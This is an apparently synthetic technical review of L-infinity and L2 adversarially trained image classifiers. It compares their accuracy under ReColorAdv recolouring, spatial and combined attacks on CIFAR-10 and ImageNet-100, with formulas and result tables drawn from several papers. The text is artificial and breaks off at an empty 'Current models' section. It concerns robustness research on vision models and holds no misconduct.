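# Accuracy of L-infinity and L2 adversarially trained image classifiers under recolouring, texture and attribute attacks

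## Background: adversarial training, accuracy under attack, and why colour changes leave the Lp ball

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, more accurate on pictures altered to fool it. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. In the classic case, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice, but it makes the classifier mistake a dog for a ship. Adversarial training adds such pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data, and it works well against the kind of alteration used in training. That alteration is nearly always a tiny, separate change to each number in the image file. An attacker can also tint the whole picture, rotate its hues, give an object a new texture or edit an attribute such as hair colour. Measurements conflict on how much accuracy an adversarially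 trained classifier keeps under those changes.

Most of these studies use two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and over a million training images, which classifiers commonly receive at 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so fractions like 8/255, meaning eight of the original steps, are common in the literature.

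### Norms and budgets

Two distances from the Lp family measure how far an altered image is from the original. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker's budget is a limit on one of these distances, and the images within it form a ball around the original, though the L-infinity ball is shaped like a cube.

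Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, adopted the field's standard limits of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. No change within these limits should alter what the picture shows. The usual L2 limit on ImageNet is 3, which Croce and Hein (2020) used to test a classifier in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The L-infinity and L2 limits allow different changes. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit, while changing a single value by about 127/255 stays within the L2 limit but far exceeds the L-infinity limit.

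### How the training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as one optimization inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The image x and its correct label y are drawn from the data D, and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label. δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes, in their case the L-infinity ball. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the largest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the classifier learns from the attacked image.

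Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each of the image's 3,072 values. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π returns the image to the ball if it has left it. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10 training, with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Networks trained on single-step attacks at this limit overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

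With ordinary training, their wide network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

TRADES, the other standard method, makes this exchange adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a simple identity. The errors under attack consist of the images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, plus those that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

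$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L(f(X), Y) \;+\; \max_{X'\in B(X,\epsilon)} L(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda \Big\}$$

The first term is the usual loss, which compares the output f(X) on the clean image with the label Y. The second finds the image X′ in the ball B of radius ε whose output differs most from the output on the clean image, and penalizes that difference. This term doesn't use the label, so it rewards consistent outputs whether or not they are correct. A smaller value of the parameter λ puts more weight on consistency. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 7.9/255.

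"Lp-trained model" here means a classifier trained with Mądry's method, TRADES or a variant of either, and "undefended model" means a classifier of the same kind trained only on clean images.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack at a specified strength. In theory, an image should count only if no allowed change causes an error, but checking this is intractable, and an actual attack can miss changes that would cause one. Croce and colleagues therefore treat every measured robust accuracy as an upper bound. A weak attack leaves the figure too high, and readers can't tell this from the figure alone.

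Some papers instead report attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. This rate depends on which images are counted. Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy for Mądry's released CIFAR-10 model, so it classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly before the attack and 4,404 after it. Among the images it classified correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on 4,310 of 8,714, or 49.5%. Counting every wrong answer over the full test set gives 56.0% for the same model and attack.

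Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong class chosen beforehand, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. Targeted attacks are harder, so a low success rate for them is weaker evidence of robustness than a low untargeted success rate.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimizes the image with full access to the model under test, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes the image on another model, then uses it on the model under test. Testing only with transfer attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD both ways. Their model kept 50.0% accuracy under the white-box attack, 64.2% when the images came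 from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

PGD can also flatter a model. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximizes. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow even though the network may be easy to fool. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed battery of four attacks:

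- PGD with automatic step sizes on the cross-entropy loss
- the same procedure on a loss built from the gap between class scores, which rescaling the scores cannot distort, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, by more than ten points in 13. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Automatic PGD on cross-entropy alone gave 69.62% for that model, so a single attack with an unsuitable loss overestimated its robust accuracy by over 40 points. Mądry's model and TRADES lost only about three points each, ending at 44.04% and 53.08%. An undefended CIFAR-10 network on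 the RobustBench leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack in both L-infinity and L2.

AutoAttack works within Lp budgets, so it doesn't provide an off-the-shelf check for colour changes. Researchers who test colour changes must establish the strength of their attack separately.

### The current level, and what it costs

Lp-trained models have improved greatly since 2019. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the RobustBench results and compares each model's clean accuracy with that of undefended networks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the MeanSparse method ranks first on all three tracks below.

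| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, top model | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack), top model | Average clean-accuracy gap to the same architecture undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.04 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.52 points |

The last column is an average over all listed models whose exact architecture has a published undefended accuracy (41, 9 and 30 models), so it does not show how much accuracy the top entry loses. It also relies on accuracies that Bunzel took from other papers and model collections, which may have used different training recipes. Bunzel has no track for L2 on ImageNet, so this report uses Croce and Hein's older figures of 55.3% clean and 28.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 3.

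Lp adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and this loss affects a model's score on every other test. An Lp-trained model is typically several points less accurate than an undefended model before any colour change, so it can also score lower after a mild one without being any more sensitive to colour.

### Where colour changes lie

RGB describes a colour by the red, green and blue values stored in an image file. HSV describes the same colour by hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation (how far it is from grey) and value (roughly, brightness), which makes it convenient for edits such as shifting every colour slightly towards blue. CIELUV has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, designed so that equal distances look about equally large to a human eye. In RGB, two pairs of colours can be the same distance apart, yet one pair can look much further apart than the other. ReColorAdv,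 the recolouring attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), can run in either RGB or CIELUV for this reason.

An Lp ball, however, measures RGB values, and ordinary colour edits are enormous by that measure. Take a CIFAR-10 image and add 0.2 to every value. The picture gets visibly brighter, and a person still recognizes the frog. The L-infinity distance is 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual budget. The L2 distance is

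$$\sqrt{3072 \times 0.2^2} \approx 11.1$$

which is about 22 times the usual budget of 0.5. (This supposes that no value started above 0.8. Clipping at 1 would shorten the L2 distance somewhat.) Running the sum backwards, the strongest uniform brightening that stays inside the L2 ball is 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. On ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the L2 budget of 3 allows only about 2/255.

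Hue changes can produce even larger distances. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees in HSV, with saturation and value fixed, turns a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), into a pure green one, (0, 1, 0). This changes two channels by 1, the largest change the scale permits. The L2 distance from that single pixel is √2 ≈ 1.41, nearly three times the L2 budget for the whole image. Changing all 1,024 pixels of a red image this way gives a distance of about 45.

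These edits fall outside the ball because they are large. A faint tint that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 stays inside the L-infinity ball, where the training covers it.

The training objective covers only perturbations inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues described a small adversarial loss as a guarantee against every allowed attack, meaning every attack inside S, and left broader notions of visual similarity to future research. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient, and mention changes to image colours among the alternatives under study.

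Robust accuracy under a colour attack could be higher or lower than the leaderboard figure. A brightness shift moves an image a long way in Lp distance, but the attacker chooses only one number, compared with 3,072 inside the Lp ball. Because the attacker has so little freedom, an undefended model that scores 0.00% under AutoAttack may well classify most images correctly after a uniform brightening.

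Published summaries disagree on whether Lp training protects against unseen attacks. Croce and colleagues list robustness to unseen perturbations among the benefits of Lp robustness. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, concluded from a suite of new ImageNet attacks that existing defences give little protection against attacks absent from training. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained models on hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and these beat L-infinity-trained models by a wide margin on such changes. That result does not show whether the L-infinity-trained models were better or worse than undefended ones. Carry-over measures this difference as the robust accuracy that an Lp-trained model gains over a comparable undefended model under an attack that neither was trained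 on. It can be negative, and measuring it requires testing both models under the same attack.

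## Testing with bounded recolouring: ReColorAdv

Laidlaw and Feizi made that comparison in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, using an attack called ReColorAdv. Under the attack, their undefended CIFAR-10 network had 3.0% accuracy, while a network of the same design with L-infinity training had 50.6%, although its training included no recoloured images. Later studies found similar accuracies for other L-infinity-trained networks, but they disagree about L2-trained ones, with CIFAR-10 figures ranging from 34% to at least 66%.

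ReColorAdv recolours an image through a single function f, which takes a colour and returns a colour. The attack applies f to every pixel, so two pixels that share a colour before the attack still share one afterwards. If one shade of red becomes lighter, it becomes lighter everywhere in the picture. An Lp attack instead adds a separate amount δ to each pixel:

$$\text{Lp attack:}\quad (x_1,\dots,x_n)\to(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)$$

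$$\text{ReColorAdv:}\quad (x_1,\dots,x_n)\to(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a uniform colour change leaves outlines and shading intact, so it can be larger than pixel noise before anyone notices it. A shift in the hue and saturation of the whole image is also a function of this kind, f(h, s, v) = (h + δ₁, s + δ₂, v). It has two parameters and can move a colour across the colour wheel. ReColorAdv's function has thousands of parameters, but it can't move any colour far.

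### The colour function

The attack first represents each pixel's colour as a point in a cube, with three coordinates between 0 and 1. For RGB, these are the usual pixel values. For CIELUV, Laidlaw and Feizi divide the lightness L by 100, and add 100 to the colour coordinates U and V before dividing them by 200.

A regular grid of points g₁, …, g_m fills the cube. For each grid point g_j, the attack learns an output colour θ_j. It optimizes only these output colours and keeps the classifier's weights fixed.

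Most pixel colours fall between grid points. For these the attack uses trilinear interpolation, a weighted average over the eight corners of the small box that surrounds the colour:

$$f(c)=\sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j\,\theta_j,\qquad w_j=\prod_{k=1}^{3}\left(1-\frac{|c_k-g_{j,k}|}{h_k}\right)$$

Here h_k is the grid spacing along coordinate k, and the eight weights add up to 1. Each corner has a weight of 1/8 when the colour is at the centre of the box, and a corner's weight approaches 1 as the colour approaches that corner.

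The attack clips each grid point's output colour so that it differs from the grid point by at most ε_k along coordinate k. This also limits the shift of every other colour. Interpolation returns c unchanged when all the output colours equal their grid points, so the shift f(c) − c is a weighted average of the eight corner shifts and can't exceed the largest of them along any coordinate.

This bound alone would still let the attack send two nearly identical greens in opposite directions. A second term discourages that by comparing the shift at each grid point with the shifts at its neighbours N(g_j):

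$$L_{\text{smooth}}(f)=\sum_{g_j}\ \sum_{g_k\in N(g_j)}\big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2$$

Laidlaw and Feizi first defined smoothness as a hard limit on these differences. They found that limit difficult to enforce during optimization, so they replaced it with a penalty. The attack can therefore use a somewhat jagged colour function if a smoother one would not fool the classifier.

ReColorAdv recolours the whole image with one function, but that function is flexible. Its RGB grid has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 points and so 46,875 adjustable numbers, against 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The size of the grid therefore does not restrict the attack on images this small. The attack is limited by the colour bound, the rule that equal colours move together, and the smoothness penalty on neighbouring grid points. These limits still leave it considerable freedom on a photograph with few exactly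 repeated colours.

### Loss, optimization and settings

The full problem is to minimize

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f,x)+\lambda\,L_{\text{smooth}}(f)$$

over all functions within the colour bound, with λ = 0.05. The adversarial part comes from an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. It works on the classifier's raw class scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. With g(x̃)_i for the score of class i on the recoloured image and y for the correct class, the untargeted version is

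$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(g(\tilde x)_y-\max_{i\neq y} g(\tilde x)_i,\ 0\Big)$$

This is positive while the correct class has the highest score and reaches zero once another class matches it. After that, only the smoothness penalty is left to reduce. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* prints the formula with the two scores swapped, which suits a targeted attack, where y is the target class. If y is instead the true label, the printed formula pushes the image towards the correct class, and the test overestimates the model's robustness.

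Laidlaw and Feizi ran Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step length for each parameter, for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and kept the result from the step with the lowest loss. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an output colour takes about 60 steps to move 0.06 and about 100 to move 0.1. Under CIELUV recolouring, the two Lp-trained models below were about five points more accurate with 100 steps than with 300.

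| Setting | RGB | CIELUV |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per coordinate, on the 0 to 1 scale | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Grid points per coordinate | 25 × 25 × 25 | 16 × 32 × 32 |
| Smoothness weight λ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adam steps and learning rate in testing | 300, 0.001 | 300, 0.001 |

The RGB bound is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual L-infinity budget. The CIELUV grid is coarser in lightness because, with a finer one, the attack sometimes gave the light and dark parts of one surface quite different colours, such as green highlights and purple shadows on a white car.

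The paper's appendix translates the CIELUV bound of 0.06 as 6 units of L and 3 units of U and V, but the rescaling above divides U and V by 200, which makes 0.06 equal to 12 units. A tester who uses the appendix's figure would allow a quarter of the change in U and V that the formula allows. Later papers quote the scaled value of 0.06.

Recolouring in CIELUV was a weaker attack than recolouring in two of the three other colour spaces tested. On an undefended network with 92.3% clean accuracy, recolouring cut accuracy to 8.2% in RGB, 4.4% in CIELUV, 2.6% in YPbPr (a video format that separates brightness from colour) and 2.1% in an approximation of HSV. Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV because the results looked better. In an example they show, the RGB attack left bright green blotches that the CIELUV attack did not. The conversion from RGB to HSV also has gradients that jump, so they replaced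 HSV's cone of colours with a six-sided pyramid.

A much simpler function than ReColorAdv's was nearly as effective on the undefended network. Laidlaw and Feizi adjusted red, green and blue with a separate curve each, much like the "curves" tool in a photo editor, and accuracy fell to 9.3%.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

For the main experiment, Laidlaw and Feizi started with a trained ResNet-32, a small network, and trained copies of it further against different attacks. They trained one copy against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 and another against CIELUV recolouring. They also tested a TRADES model. The last column gives accuracy under an L-infinity attack at 8/255.

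| Model | Clean | RGB recolouring | CIELUV recolouring | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on CIELUV recolouring | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| L-infinity-trained | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 53.6% |

The carry-over for the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 is 47.6 points under CIELUV recolouring and 69.0 under RGB recolouring. Its 7.4-point loss in clean accuracy is small by comparison. RGB recolouring reduced the TRADES model's accuracy by only 3.1 points from its clean accuracy. Laidlaw and Feizi attribute the transfer to the fact that L-infinity and recolouring attacks both change pixel values without moving the pixels.

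The choice of colour space deserves more attention than it usually gets. It hardly matters on the undefended network, where accuracy is 5.9% or 3.0%, but it changes accuracy by 24 points on the L-infinity-trained network and by 22 on TRADES. Someone who checks an RGB implementation on an undefended model will see accuracy collapse, conclude that the attack is strong, and then report that Lp training almost solves recolouring, even though the TRADES model misclassifies about two in five test images under CIELUV.

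At these settings, ReColorAdv is a weaker attack on CIFAR-10 than the L-infinity attack. Both Lp-trained models score higher under recolouring than under the L-infinity attack they trained for, but so does the undefended network, by a small margin, and the two budgets have no common scale. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the Lp-trained models handle colour better than pixel noise.

ReColorAdv can also break an undefended classifier through small, colour-dependent changes in lightness alone. Laidlaw and Feizi trained an undefended network that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it, so it detects changes in lightness but not in hue. Its accuracy was 88.3% on clean images and 4.1% under CIELUV recolouring, barely more than the network that sees colour kept. A model that keeps 50% accuracy under ReColorAdv may owe much of that to its tolerance of lightness changes,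 so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a change in hue, such as a green sky.

Laidlaw and Feizi describe their own networks as ResNet-32s, but the captions of their example images call the TRADES model a WideResNet, a much wider design. The TRADES model's lead over the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 may therefore come from its architecture as well as its training method, and the undefended ResNet-32 isn't a proper baseline for it.

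The L-infinity-trained model is also weak by usual standards. Half of every training batch consisted of clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images only. Its accuracy was 30.6% under the L-infinity attack, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's wide network under 20-step PGD at the same budget. The TRADES model scored 53.6% under the same attack, close to the 53.08% that Croce and Hein measured for TRADES with AutoAttack, so the test was about as hard as the standard one and doesn't explain the difference. A better L-infinity-trained model might well have scored higher than 50.6% under recolouring.

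Small differences between the paper's figures mean little. When the evaluation was repeated with fewer attack steps, the clean accuracy of some models changed by up to half a percentage point, though the number of attack steps can't affect accuracy on clean images.

On ImageNet, Laidlaw and Feizi attacked only an undefended Inception-v4 network. They show the recoloured images but give no accuracy for an Lp-trained ImageNet model.

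### Recolouring combined with spatial and L-infinity changes

Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with the L-infinity attack and with StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly along a smooth flow field. The combined attack applies the component attacks to the image one after another and optimizes all their parameters together.

Combining the two attacks can produce images that neither could produce alone. For example, a greyscale image might have two pixels of value 0.8, with one attack allowed to darken the whole image by up to 10% and the other allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening gives 0.72 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives 0.75 and 0.72. The pixel-by-pixel attack alone couldn't have moved the second pixel by 0.08, and darkening alone would have kept the two pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the same is true in general when the scaling limit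 ε₂ is larger than the additive limit ε₁ and the image has at least one pixel brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

The CIFAR-10 accuracies, all with CIELUV recolouring, were these:

| Model | Spatial alone | Recolouring + spatial | Recolouring + L-infinity | Spatial + L-infinity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity-trained | 16.0% | 11.7% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
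| TRADES | 26.6% | 17.5% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

TRADES's drop to 5.7% accuracy under the three combined attacks comes mainly from the spatial and L-infinity attacks, which together reduce accuracy to 8.6%. Adding recolouring lowers it by another 2.9 points. Training on all three attacks didn't help. A ResNet-32 trained this way kept 3.6% accuracy under the same combination.

Combining recolouring with L-infinity noise gives better evidence about colour. It lowers TRADES's accuracy from 53.6% under the L-infinity attack alone to 22.0%, and some of the added errors are on images that neither attack causes the model to misclassify by itself. TRADES classified 84.4% of the images correctly before any attack, 59.2% under recolouring and 53.6% under the L-infinity attack. If images misclassified at the start stayed misclassified, at least 59.2 + 53.6 − 84.4 = 28.4% of the images must have been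 classified correctly under both separate attacks. Only 22.0% were classified correctly under the combination, so at least 6.4% of the images were misclassified only when the attacks were combined.

A good ReColorAdv score therefore indicates robustness only to recolouring on its own. An L-infinity-trained model has some tolerance for each kind of change but can still fail when the two are combined.

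### Later measurements, including L2-trained models

The 2019 experiment had no L2-trained model. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) added one and used the same architecture for all its models. It also used ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reported results for more models. All four studies used a ReColorAdv bound of 0.06 or the "original" bound, which is also 0.06 in CIELUV.

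| Study | Dataset and architecture | Training norm and budget | Attack bound and steps | Clean | Under ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Functional Adversarial Attacks* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | none | 0.06, 300 | 92.2% | 3.0% |
| same | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.06, 300 | 84.8% | 50.6% |
| same | CIFAR-10, apparently WideResNet | L-infinity (TRADES), not given | 0.06, 300 | 84.4% | 59.2% |
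| Laidlaw and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | none | original, 200 | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| same | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L-infinity, not given | original, 200 | 86.8% | 54.5% |
| same | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L-infinity (TRADES), not given | original, 200 | 84.9% | 60.6% |
| same | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L2, not given | original, 200 | 85.0% | 53.5% |
| same | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | none | 0.06, 200 | 89.1% | 2.4% |
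| same | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | L-infinity, not given | 0.06, 200 | 81.7% | 37.5% |
| same | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | L2, not given | 0.06, 200 | 75.3% | 31.2% |
| Dai and colleagues (2022) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L-infinity, 8/255 | original, not given | 82.8% | at least 47.5% |
| same | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | original, not given | 85.9% | at least 49.9% |
| same | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2, 0.5 | original, not given | 88.5% | at least 66.5% |
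| Dai and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.06, 20 | 85.5% | 56.3% |
| same | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L2, 0.5 (first model) | 0.06, 20 | 91.2% | 44.9% |
| same | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L2, 0.5 (second model) | 0.06, 20 | 91.1% | 33.7% |

The L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 agree well, with Mądry-style training giving 50.6%, 54.5% and 56.3% on three quite different networks. The last figure may be slightly high, since the attack ran for only 20 steps. The ResNet-50 rows also show that the TRADES lead of 2019 wasn't due only to a bigger network. With the architecture held fixed, TRADES still beats Mądry-style training by 6.1 points under recolouring, despite a clean accuracy 1.9 points lower.

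Laidlaw and colleagues found that training on ReColorAdv protected against recolouring better than L-infinity training did, contradicting a 2019 result. Their ResNet-50, trained on ReColorAdv for 100 epochs, had 93.4% clean accuracy and 65.0% accuracy under the attack, the latter ten points above their L-infinity-trained model. Doubling the attack bound in training raised accuracy under the attack to 81.2%. Under L-infinity AutoAttack at 8/255, the two ReColorAdv-trained models had only 8.5% and 12.5% accuracy, so L-infinity training protects against bounded recolouring far better than recolouring training protects against L-infinity noise.

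#### ImageNet-100

On ImageNet-100, L-infinity training raises accuracy under ReColorAdv by 35.1 points, compared with 54.1 for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 trained on ReColorAdv keeps 69.3% accuracy under that attack, so L-infinity training supplies about half the improvement that direct training does, compared with more than four fifths on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity-trained network also does worse under ReColorAdv (37.5%) than under AutoAttack (55.7%), whereas on CIFAR-10 the Lp-trained models did better under recolouring than under their own attack.

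That reversal may be due to the budgets as much as the images. Laidlaw and colleagues tested L-infinity robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet-100, but kept the recolouring bound the same. They don't state the budgets used to train the Lp models, so readers can't tell how much of the smaller carry-over comes from a smaller training budget and how much from larger, more detailed pictures with a hundred classes.

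The L2-trained ImageNet-100 model is robust to a wider range of attacks than the L-infinity-trained model, but it is less accurate under recolouring (31.2% against 37.5%). This is partly because its clean accuracy is lower, though it also retains a smaller share of that accuracy (41% against 46%). The L2-trained model is more accurate under StAdv (22.8% against 4.6%) and under an attack that perturbs the image's JPEG encoding (56.6% against 10.8%).

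#### The disagreement over L2 training

The L2 figures on CIFAR-10 are hard to compare. The highest, 66.5%, is a lower bound on accuracy under recolouring alone, because Dai and colleagues (2022) counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both ReColorAdv and the attack used in training. Their L2-trained ResNet-18 classified 66.65% of images correctly under the L2 attack alone and 66.52% on the stricter count, so recolouring caused about 13 more errors per 10,000 images. For the L-infinity-trained networks, the two figures are identical to the last decimal, so recolouring caused no further errors.

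Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the same L2 budget of 0.5, and its accuracy was 69.7% under the L2 attack and 44.9% under ReColorAdv. Recolouring was therefore far more damaging than the L2 attack, whereas it added almost nothing to the L2 attack in the other paper, which has the same first author and uses the same nominal bound.

A weak attack is the most obvious explanation for the 2022 study's higher accuracies, although recolouring in that study did lower an L2-trained ResNet-18 from 84.99% to 72.15% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The 2025 attack used only 20 steps, but this wouldn't explain its lower accuracies, because a short attack should make accuracy too high. The architectures differ, and the implementations may differ too. Neither paper's main text gives enough information to identify the cause.

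The two L2-trained networks from 2025 are even more awkward. They have the same architecture and training budget, and on the usual measures they are practically twins:

| L2-trained WideResNet-28-10 | Clean | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 91.17% | 69.70% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| Second model | 91.08% | 70.02% | 29.38% | 33.69% |

Clean and Lp accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but recolouring accuracy differs by eleven. Whether the training run or the attack causes this gap, a single ReColorAdv figure for an L2-trained model is reliable to within about ten points at best. A five-point difference measured once is therefore not enough to rank two L2 training methods.

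Laidlaw and colleagues got 53.5% accuracy for their L2-trained ResNet-50, possibly in part because they trained it on larger perturbations. They tested it at an L2 distance of 1, twice the usual limit. It also has lower clean accuracy than the 2025 networks and higher accuracy under the L-infinity attack (39.5%), and training on larger L2 perturbations would produce both differences.

With these caveats, the results support only modest conclusions. Every L2-trained model in the table kept at least 28 points more accuracy than the undefended models. In the three comparisons that hold the architecture fixed and measure recolouring alone, L-infinity training was level with L2 training (54.5% and 53.5%) or ahead of it. The 2022 lower bounds can't show which training method is better, because a lower bound of 47.5% for L-infinity training is compatible with a true figure well above 66.5%.

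#### Training for steadier outputs

Dai and colleagues (2025) added penalties to Mądry-style training that, like the one in TRADES, reward steady outputs, and recolouring accuracy rose with every one. Their main proposal, adversarial L2 regularization, adds this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here h gives the raw class scores, S is the set of allowed changes, and the average runs over the training images. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight. The "L2" in the name refers to the distance between scores, so the method works with an L-infinity attack as well. A cheaper version replaces the worst allowed change with random noise. For the L-infinity-trained WideResNet, the results were:

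| Added penalty | Clean | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial L2 regularization | 83.2% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.7% | 46.1% | 70.5% |
| Uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 70.0% |

The adversarial penalty raised accuracy under recolouring by 4.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The noise penalties raised accuracy under recolouring by about 14 points but lowered clean accuracy more. For the second L2-trained network, the gains under recolouring ranged from 17 points with the adversarial penalty to nearly 27 with uniform noise, and these gains are too large to be explained by the eleven-point scatter.

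In the last row, the network with uniform noise is more than ten points less accurate than the plain L-infinity-trained network under the L-infinity attack, but nearly 14 points more accurate under ReColorAdv. Among L-infinity-trained models, one accuracy can rise as the other falls, so an L-infinity leaderboard is not a reliable guide to accuracy under recolouring.

Laidlaw and colleagues got comparable accuracy without an Lp norm. Their perceptual adversarial training bounds the training attack by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal responses to two images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was 71.0% accurate under ReColorAdv, again with no recolouring in training, and 82.4% accurate on clean images.

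#### Current models

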